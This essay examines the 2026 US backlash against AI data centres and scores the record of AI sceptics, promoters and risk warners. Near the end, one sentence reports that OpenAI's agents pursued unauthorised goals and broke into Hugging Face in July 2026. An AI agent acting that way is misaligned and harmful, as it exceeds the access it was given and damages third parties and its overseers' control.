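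In New York, state legislators proposed a three-year pause and later passed a bill for a one-year one. Governor Kathy Hochul then ordered a one-year pause on her own (Hughes, 2026, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*). Her order covers data centres that draw 50 megawatts or more (Stanciuc, 2026, *New York freezes new data centres for a year*). Business groups warned that it could hurt the state (Hughes and Chayes, 2026, *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York*).

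The pollster Anna Greenberg called the movement "bottom up". She said that people's views depended largely on how close they lived to a data centre, but that the buildings had also come to symbolise Silicon Valley's excesses. Brookings, a think tank, similarly described data centres as "a convenient proxy" for wider worries about the economy, and rejected the idea that technology companies merely had a communications problem. The movement's breadth also supports Greenberg's view, because its members are unlikely to get their opinions from the same commentators. William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate in Michigan, said that it included environmentalists, people who had voted for Trump three times, and opponents of vaccines.

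But a movement that starts among residents can still have leaders. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, points out that Black environmental organisers had been fighting data centres for years before the election. They had local knowledge, but they were also trying to persuade their neighbours. Greenberg's evidence shows that residents turned against data centres before most politicians did, but not that they did so before anyone had tried to persuade them.

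### Who explains the power bill

Opponents mostly give local reasons. In a Fox News poll that Alexander cites, energy and water ranked first, with dislike of AI far below. When researchers at the University of Massachusetts asked 1,000 Americans to explain their views in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment and 15% their quality of life, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

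Opposition to data centres also grows the closer they are to home. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) describes a Stockton University poll in which New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres in the country as a whole, but 52% opposed them in their state and 65% in their own town. If general hostility to AI were driving these answers, location should have made less difference.

This favours the third account, but people can see that a power bill has risen without knowing why. In a University of Houston poll, 76% of Texas voters expected a new local data centre to raise their bill. Such a data centre may not exist yet, so voters must have formed that expectation partly from what others told them. One source was political advertising. In an advertisement for Gina Hinojosa, the Democratic candidate for governor of Texas, someone asks a chatbot, "Why is my electric bill going up?",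 and the answer blames Abbott and data centres.

Beliefs about AI's water use depend even more on what people hear from others. Nolan writes that most AI data centres may use less water than some early estimates suggested, though some have harmed local supplies, and that the belief that they use vast amounts has persisted. Few people have seen a data centre affect a reservoir, so most of those who worry about water must have heard about it from a neighbour, a campaigner or the news.

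### What the midterms showed

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 47 local measures about data centres. By Lundry's count, the side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, with 73% of about 260,000 votes. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) used a shorter list from the election site Ballotpedia and found the same exception. It was in Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of 430 voters rejected a measure that didn't mention data centres but would have required an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects.

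Ballot wording mattered elsewhere too. The side that wanted restrictions averaged 76% when the ballot included the words "data center" and 64% when it didn't.

These places weren't typical of the country, because a town is more likely to hold a vote if its residents are already angry. In Wilmington, Ohio, residents had collected signatures to put four rezonings on the ballot. About 80% of voters chose to overturn them, even though the developer's deal had reportedly fallen through months earlier. In Piqua, another Ohio city, voters removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported a $1 billion Meta data centre.

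National surveys show that the opposition went well beyond these towns. Exit polls for NBC and CBS both found that 76% of voters opposed a data centre in their community. In the CBS poll, the figure was 87% among Democrats, 78% among independents and 62% among Republicans. Whether this changed anyone's vote for Congress is less clear, because the answer depends on the question:

| Survey | Question | Result |
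|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | Were AI and data centres a crucial or major factor? | 56% said yes |
| AP Voter Poll | Were AI data centres crucial? | About 25% said yes |
| TrueDot | What was the most important issue? | 3% said data centres |
| TrueDot, one half of the sample | How much did candidates' positions on data centres influence your vote? | 57% said "a lot" or "some" |
| TrueDot, the other half | Did those positions influence your vote at all? | 33% said yes |

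OpenAI paid for the TrueDot survey and would presumably prefer the low figures. But an NBC poll in October also found that only 3% considered data centres the most important issue. TrueDot split its sample at random, so the 24-point difference probably comes from the wording. Many people will say an issue mattered at least somewhat if a pollster asks how much it mattered.

Candidates who campaigned on data centres had mixed results. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reported that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown beat the Republican Jon Husted by about five points after calling him "the face of data centers". But according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), Democrats who featured data centres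 in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't.

Reason suggests that Republicans had turned against data centres too, which made it harder for Democrats to stand out. Candidates in difficult races may also have been more willing to campaign on the issue. Abbott halted permits in September and still lost. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republican voters who opposed data centres still voted Republican, and the cost of living, corruption and the war in Iran mattered to more people than data centres did.

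Lundry says the election was about affordability, and data centres were the part of it that people could see and vote against. This seems the best reading of the surveys, so the landslide votes on data centres probably overstate how many people were voting against AI itself. Both parties had been advertising on the issue for months by November, so the results show how far the hostility had spread, not where it began.

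### What the industry's money bought

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The most they spent on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million, for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

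Heavy spending didn't guarantee a win for supporters of regulation either. In June's Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law. Public First, a network that wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result wasn't a vote against regulation.

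White (2026) reported in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that candidates backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. But most of the super PACs' money came from crypto groups, which spent about $170 million, including $64 million in Ohio to keep Brown out of the Senate, according to White (2026) in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*.

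Build American AI had been campaigning for data centres in Ohio, where voters decided 21 of the local measures in November. All 21 went against data centres. The votes were an early test of the campaign, which the group planned to expand for the 2027 legislative sessions.

If campaigns could easily create public opinion, the side with this much money should have done better. The failures count only somewhat against the first account, since it may be much easier to persuade people that a data centre will raise their bills than that it won't, because their bills have already gone up.

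### Jeers and attacks

In 2026, students booed graduation speakers including Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who had been welcoming the arrival of AI. Gallup had already found rising anger among young people, so the students were expressing an existing mood. Later crowds may also have copied earlier ones.

On 10 April a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's house. About an hour later, police arrested a 20-year-old from Texas outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to smash his way in with a chair. Two days later, someone fired a gun near Altman's property. Police arrested two people, but it was unclear whether Altman was the target. In November 2025 OpenAI had told employees to shelter in place after a man threatened to attack staff at its San Francisco offices.

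The man accused of attacking Altman's house had a manifesto that warned of humanity's "extinction" from AI. Some people online blamed "AI doomers" for the attacks, and the campaign groups Pause AI and Stop AI faced questions. The manifesto suggests a motive for the first attack, but it doesn't explain the shooting.

Nobody has experienced extinction, so the accused man must have picked up the idea somewhere. It could have come from people who warn about AI risk or from the AI executives who have said similar things, including Altman, who signed the 2023 statement. The attack therefore doesn't favour the first account over the second. It is also weak evidence about the wider public, most of whom are more worried about other harms.

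### What the companies say now

Executives have toned down some of their forecasts. Krugman writes that Amodei and Altman have tried to walk back their predictions of mass job losses. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, told the Wall Street Journal that the industry can't say "all white-collar jobs are gone" and also expect to use all the power for data centres. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon wrote that AI companies were burning "huge amounts of the commons on public trust" to score minor points against one another.

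The companies building data centres have moved from promising growth to promising that neighbours won't pay for it. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Oracle, OpenAI and xAI signed a pledge from President Trump committing them to pay for the power generation and grid upgrades their projects need. Industry officials also described training programmes and community funds, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026). Build American AI, which had been emphasising competition with China, now says the United States should build data centres while protecting families, communities and the environment. Curi reported that the group praised Abbott for making companies pay for what they use.

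Other changes are mainly about presentation. Higgsfield, which makes AI video tools, has a ten-person team that studies the audiences of the creators it works with, and a system for estimating whether a campaign will provoke a backlash. OpenAI was less careful when it took influencers to a luxury retreat in New York's Hudson Valley. Axios' *The AI perception bubble* described how the influencers' followers and others criticised them for promoting the company. By October Altman had said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

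These responses show what the companies think went wrong. Softer forecasts make sense if executives' own words caused the backlash, and paying for power makes sense if people are angry about their electricity bills. An influencer trip makes sense if the industry only needs better publicity. The companies have tried all three, so they may not know which explanation is right either.

### How far the evidence separates the accounts

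Whether commentary leads or follows the backlash depends on the grievance. Artists objected to image generators within weeks of seeing them, before the best-known sceptical newsletters had much of an audience. Fear of extinction must come from commentators, executives or fiction, and Hoes and Gilardi showed that a few headlines can increase it. Warnings about jobs, layoffs and news coverage all came at the same time, and no available study separates their effects.

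Data centres provide the strongest evidence that hostility began with the public. Residents were stopping projects while governors in both parties still wanted them, and opponents mostly complained about local costs. But the backlash probably depended on commentary as well as experience. People knew that their bills were rising, and organisers, reporters and candidates told them that data centres were the reason.

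Once politicians saw the anger, they ran advertisements about it, which reached people who had never lived near a data centre. A movement that began in a few angry towns could have grown this way, with commentary following the backlash at first and leading it later. Asking which came first is therefore partly the wrong question for the later stages.

Researchers could test this by surveying the same people several times in towns where a company is about to announce a data centre, and in similar towns where none is planned. If experience matters most, opposition should rise mainly in the first group. If commentary matters most, it should rise in both, and faster among people who see more of the coverage. The companies' pledge to pay for their own power offers another test. Where they keep it and bills stop rising, opposition should fall if the bills caused it, but people may go on blaming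 data centres if they learned to do so from someone they trust.

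## How the commentators' predictions have fared

Sceptics have forecast that AI would stop improving, and by December 2026 that forecast had failed. Their forecast that AI's makers would run out of money was still unresolved. Critics of many kinds have warned that AI would put people out of work. Jobs were disappearing in some of the occupations most exposed to AI, but economists still disagreed about how much of the loss AI had caused.

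### AI kept improving

In the summer of 2024 Ed Zitron wrote that generative AI "cannot do much more than it is currently doing", as The Argument recalls. According to Luu, one of his reasons was that models already made up falsehoods about as rarely as they ever would. Luu noticed a way round this at the time. A program can have a model write some code, test it, and send it back for another attempt until it passes. Suppose the model gets the code right 60% of the time, each attempt is independent, and the tests catch every mistake. The chance that at least one of five attempts works is

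1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.99

so a model that often fails can still produce code that works. Real tests miss some mistakes, but coding agents now work in roughly this way.

Zitron also denied that AI had recently improved. In December 2024 he wrote that AI products had been "trapped in amber for over a year". In his April 2025 post *Reality Check*, he said that models had "yet to show meaningful improvement over the past few years". In January 2026 he called them "basically the same as they were a year ago". Luu notes that these statements together imply almost no progress from late 2023 to early 2026, though Zitron admitted limited improvement in mid-2026.

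These claims were wrong. The evaluator METR measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 2026) reported that this figure rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours by November 2026, partly on new and harder tasks. The best score on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026). Mathematicians resolved 32 of their 100 most-discussed open problems in six months, during a wave of AI results, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026).

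When the Hacker News user simianwords posted a list of Zitron's failed predictions, someone replied that Zitron had been right because benchmarks show AI improving only linearly. But linear improvement means the technology hasn't peaked, and benchmark scores capped at 100% can't keep doubling. METR's measure has no such cap and has been doubling every few months.

Gary Marcus's predictions are easier to defend, although his essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" appeared in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. His main claim was that making language models bigger wouldn't be enough. Much of the progress since 2024 has come from other methods, such as training models to reason at length and letting them use tools. This partly supports his view of how AI would improve, but he was also doubtful about how soon it would.

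In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. A sceptic can reasonably say that AI isn't ready to replace Epoch's researchers, but not that it stopped improving in 2024.

### Revenue grew, and so did losses

Forecasts about money are harder to judge because revenue and profit can move in opposite directions. In *The Generative AI Con*, Zitron ridiculed Anthropic's revenue forecasts for 2027 of $12 billion in the most likely case and $34.5 billion in a more optimistic one. By April 2026 Anthropic was reportedly taking in $2.3–2.5 billion a month, an annual rate of about $28–30 billion, which was already well above the most likely case for 2027.

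In *Reality Check*, Zitron called OpenAI's forecasts "ridiculous, obscene and fantastical". They included revenue of $29 billion in 2026. OpenAI said at the end of March that it was making $2 billion a month, and it reportedly made $10 billion in the third quarter. If it made $2 billion a month throughout the first half and the fourth quarter merely matches the third, its revenue for the year will be

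(6 × $2 billion) + $10 billion + $10 billion = $32 billion

Zitron was right that the companies were losing a lot of money. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). It spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in, not counting the costs that the adjusted figure leaves out. Growth may also have slowed. In December Fortune reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue, at about $50 billion, had hardly changed in two months.

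OpenAI has promised to spend much more than it earns. The Miami Herald puts its planned spending at over $852 billion by the end of 2030. Spread over five years, that is about $170 billion a year, more than three times its annualised revenue. Investors have covered the difference so far, including through a $122 billion funding round.

Investors became more nervous in the autumn. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index heavily weighted towards technology companies, fell 5.5% and ended the day about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. On 4 December the Nasdaq was slightly lower than it had been on 5 November.

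This was a sharp fall but much smaller than the dot-com crash, in which the Nasdaq 100 lost 77%. The Nasdaq Composite was still about 50% higher than in March 2024, when Zitron first asked whether AI had peaked. He once predicted that the bubble would burst "no later than Q2 2026". Even if the autumn fall turns out to be the start of a crash, it came two quarters after his deadline.

The Argument counts at least six occasions on which Zitron said the bubble was about to burst. Anyone who keeps predicting a crash has a good chance of seeing one eventually. If shares have a 15% chance of falling sharply in any given year, the chance of at least one sharp fall in five years is

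1 − 0.85⁵ ≈ 56%

without any special insight into AI. A forecaster deserves more credit for naming the year, or for naming the company that fails first and explaining why.

A crash in AI shares would affect people who never chose to buy them but own them through index funds. In October Zitron calculated that nine companies that depend on the AI trade, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, made up 46.5% of the Nasdaq 100. If those nine lost half their value and the rest of the index did not change, a fund that tracks the index would lose about 23%.

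It is not yet clear whether the companies can turn their revenue into profit before investors lose patience. A commenter quoted in *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026) thinks programmers will move to cheaper open models, which anyone can download and run, making AI a commodity. The Argument agrees that a good enough open model could sink both OpenAI and Anthropic, but says the companies renting out computers to run it might do very well. AI could therefore be a good business for other companies even if Zitron is right about OpenAI.

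### Jobs

Job losses have some of the best data of any harm that critics warn about. Dario Amodei's 2025 forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years has until 2030 to come true. In November 2026 a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implied. According to Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023 while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Companies had cut jobs mostly by not hiring rather than by laying people off.

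The report names AI as a possible cause, but the decline began too early for AI to explain all of it. ChatGPT had been out for only five months in April 2023, and few companies had reorganised any work around it. Interest rates had risen steeply over the previous year, and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The figure of 1.5 million is also based on the assumption that the old trend would otherwise have continued.

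Economists have tried to separate AI from these other causes by comparing workers within the same company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used American payroll records to study jobs in which AI can do much of the work, such as programming and customer service. Since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the most exposed jobs relative to the least exposed ones, while older workers in the same jobs did better. A company's general difficulties wouldn't produce this pattern, because they should also affect its young workers in less exposed jobs. But young programmers may have suffered most because companies had hired too many programmers.

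*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, found that any average effect of chatbots on pay or hours was no larger than 1%. They surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because companies could be hiring fewer beginners while pay and hours hold up for people who already have jobs. Both also used data from before the much stronger AI agents of 2026.

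Call centres are a more recent test. Their worldwide employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026). The decline began in rich countries. Some of those jobs may have moved abroad, since the Philippine industry reports adding about 60,000 workers in 2025. But relocation can't explain a fall in the worldwide total, and chatbots are probably part of the cause.

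The evidence supports a moderate version of the harm critics' claim, that AI has reduced hiring in some exposed jobs. It doesn't support the claim that AI has already caused mass unemployment, since the country gained 3.7 million jobs overall by the Burning Glass count. But AI has kept improving despite forecasts that it would stagnate, which makes further job losses more likely. Critics who warned of job losses because they expected AI to become good at the work now have a stronger case than those who thought it never would.

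### Luu's review of Zitron

Luu began the most detailed review of a sceptic's record after seeing a screenshot of a Reddit post that mocked Zitron's predictions. The post came from a forum for people who want AI to develop faster, so its author might have picked the worst ones. Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without specifying right or wrong ones, and read or skimmed the posts it linked to. Luu removed predictions that ChatGPT had misread, that nobody could prove wrong or that were almost certain to come true, and scored only those whose outcomes were already known.

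One prediction concerned Google's target of 500 million users for its chatbot Gemini by the end of 2025. Zitron called this "so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired", and named Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. He had some evidence, as the web analytics firm Similarweb had counted only 47.3 million visitors to Gemini's website in January.

| Date | Regular users of Gemini | Source |
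|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 350 million | Zitron |
| November 2025 | Over 650 million | Fortune (2025) |
| End of 2025 | 750 million | Luu |
| May 2026 | 900 million | The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) |

In April 2025 Zitron objected that the number was high only because Google had begun replacing its older voice assistant with Gemini. This is a good reason not to treat every user as an enthusiast, but it doesn't support his prediction, which was about the number of users. The prediction also fits poorly with his claim that Google was desperate enough to push AI into everything, since a company doing that could easily reach 500 million users.

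In a talk in November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. Their revenue has grown faster since:

| Company | Revenue in 2025 | Growth in 2025 | Growth in first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $201 billion | 22% | 30% |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | $403 billion | 15% | 23% |
| Microsoft | $305 billion | 17% | 18% |

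Zitron's evidence that Meta was dying was an apparent fall in Facebook's users. Luu traces this to a low outside estimate that most other estimates contradict. Even a real fall wouldn't have shown that the whole company was dying. Zitron also thought that even a price of $10 billion was implausible for the coding tool Cursor, which sold for $60 billion in 2026.

Luu defends Zitron against one of the Reddit post's claims, that he wrongly predicted OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Luu doesn't count this as a success, because a company that spends more than it earns has to do one or the other.

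Counting such predictions can make a bad forecaster look good. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, takes the probability that someone gave an event, subtracts 1 if it happened or 0 if it didn't, and squares the result. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Someone who is 99% sure of four things that don't happen scores about 0.98. If the same person adds 100 near-certainties that all come true, the average falls to

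(4 × 0.98 + 100 × 0) / 104 ≈ 0.04

which looks excellent, although the four predictions that anyone cared about were all wrong.

The review has weaknesses of its own. Asking ChatGPT again might produce a different list of predictions, and nobody else independently scored them. Luu decided which ones were too vague or too obvious to count, and clearly finds Zitron exasperating. Luu also treats Zitron's insults as if they stated a probability of about 99.9999%, but someone who says Pichai should be fired may only be angry. Luu admits that the post almost certainly contains errors, and has already corrected one about which OpenAI model Zitron meant. These problems make any exact score unreliable, but they matter less for the Gemini, Cursor and Meta predictions, which readers can check for themselves.

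Zitron doesn't appear to have answered Luu directly. On 20 November Zitron (2026), in *Premium*, complained that people who call a bubble early are told that "being early is the same thing as being wrong". He wrote that the bubble was "yet to burst" but clearly about to. He also said his thesis was that AI's capabilities and returns "have been and are overstated". This is much safer than his earlier claim that AI had peaked, because a technology can improve enormously and still fall short of its advertising.

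He accuses promoters of being vague too. He says they now concede that AI is a bubble but insist there will be winners, without saying who will win or when.

### Promoters and risk warners

Many promoters and risk warners have in fact made dated predictions, and plenty of them failed:

| Date | Who | Prediction | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1999 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | A war fought with nanotechnology before 2015 | Wrong |
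| 2001 | Ray Kurzweil, futurist | Unlimited human lifespans by 2011 | Wrong |
| 2016 | Geoffrey Hinton | AI replaces radiologists within five years | Wrong |
| 2019 | Elon Musk | Over a million robotaxis in 2020 | Wrong |
| 2021 | Daniel Kokotajlo | AI assistants take off by 2026 | Right, though they took off sooner |
| Early 2025 | Google | 500 million Gemini users by the end of the year | Right |
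| March 2025 | Dario Amodei | AI writes 90% of code within three to six months | Too early for most companies, but AI now writes most code at the leading AI labs |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | An AI "research intern" by September 2026 | Right, according to OpenAI |

These examples are well known because they are striking, so they can't show which camp forecasts best. Some results also depend on who judges them. OpenAI declared its own AI research intern a success, then reported that in October its agents completed about 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks staff gave them.

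Promoters' predictions often failed because they assumed that people would adopt a technology as soon as it worked. Morris gives the example of self-driving cars, which now have better safety records than human drivers. Regulation, infrastructure and public distrust have still kept most of them off the roads. Chatbots spread much faster because anyone could try one in a browser. A promoter can therefore be right about what a technology can do but years too early in predicting its effects on jobs or medicine.

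Amodei's boldest forecast is still unresolved. He wrote in February 2025 that AI resembling a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive by 2026 or 2027, and would almost certainly arrive by 2030. The mathematical results of 2026 make this look more plausible, but Epoch's tests suggest that AI still struggles with ordinary office research.

Yudkowsky has done better on at least one recent question. In 2021 he and Paul Christiano, a less pessimistic safety researcher, recorded the odds they gave to an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky said at least 16% and Christiano said at most 8%. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. An observer who had trusted the two equally should now favour Yudkowsky by about

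16 / (16 + 8) ≈ 67%

to 33%. This is a modest gain, since both of them had expected it not to happen, and it comes from a single question about mathematics.

Predictions of extinction are almost impossible to score in the same way. If one came true, nobody would be left to record it. Survival is also weak evidence over short periods. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% over ten years, spread evenly, gives humanity about a 99% chance of surviving any one year, while someone who sees no danger gives it 100%. Surviving to the end of 2026 therefore tells us almost nothing about which of them is right.

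Risk warners also make smaller predictions, which people can check. OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model in February 2019 for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of any. But warners had also long said that capable AI systems would pursue goals in ways their makers hadn't authorised, and OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face. The break-in supports that warning, but it doesn't show that such systems will become able to kill everyone or will try to.

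Nobody seems to have used a single method to review the predictions of people who promote AI, doubt it or warn about it. The closest is an earlier review by Luu, who took futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones and so at least didn't choose them for their successes or failures. Nearly all of them predicted badly. Kurzweil's admirers still say his predictions were 86% accurate, but Luu checked the same predictions and got 7%.

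### Why followers stay

Luu read many online discussions of Zitron to see how his supporters deal with his failed predictions. Besides complaining that critics attack his style, they had several common replies:

| Defence | How well it works |
|---|---|
| The critic refuted one claim but ignored others | It may show that the critic chose an easy target, but the refuted claim is still wrong |
| He never said that | His posts are online, and some of them do say it |
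| He isn't wrong, just early | It is reasonable for a crash, but not for a claim that AI had already stopped improving |
| Promoters make bad predictions too | True, but it doesn't improve his |
| AI really hasn't improved since 2023 or 2024 | False |

The defence that Zitron is merely early shows how a bundle of beliefs can protect its weakest one. Supporters who hear that AI has improved can point to OpenAI's losses, which are real, and feel that he has been right all along. Similarly, when the subject was whether AI video had improved, someone replying to simianwords said that OpenAI's video app Sora had gone and that nobody wanted AI video except for memes, jokes and misinformation. That may be a good point about the market, but it doesn't address whether the videos had got better.

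The most famous explanation for this kind of loyalty comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their assistants secretly joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago and said beings from space had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954. Believers expected a flying saucer to rescue them. In the book's account, neither the flood nor the saucer came, Martin said she had received a message that the group's faith had saved the world, and members who had avoided publicity began looking for converts. Festinger and his colleagues argued that people who have given up jobs or possessions for a belief find it painful to admit it was false, and that persuading others eases the pain.

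The political scientist Thomas Kelly challenged this account in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), using newly unsealed papers from the study. Kelly found that the group had looked for converts well before the flood was due, and that it broke up soon afterwards and Martin recanted. The researchers had also interfered by inventing psychic messages, and Riecken had posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted causing the events at the climax of the story. Kelly concludes that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew this.

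Kelly's findings don't refute the whole theory, because psychologists have other evidence that people try to make their beliefs fit what they have done. But the book is no longer good evidence that a failed prophecy makes believers more committed. Newsletter readers were never much like the believers in the book, since few of them have given up more than $70 a year and some time on Reddit.

People may have ordinary reasons to keep reading Zitron after his predictions fail. Most lose nothing when he misjudges the price of Cursor, unless they bet on it, and some don't read him for predictions at all. In another reply to simianwords, a commenter said that nobody can time a bubble, so Zitron's predictions "aren't relevant" and his analysis and data are what count. Someone could sensibly subscribe for the analysis and data, as long as they don't treat the data as proof of his next prediction.

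Followers may also be less loyal than they look, because people who change their minds tend to leave quietly. If 10,000 of a newsletter's 80,000 subscribers cancel in a year and 15,000 new people join, the list grows to 85,000. To an outsider, the writer's failed predictions would seem not to have driven anyone away.
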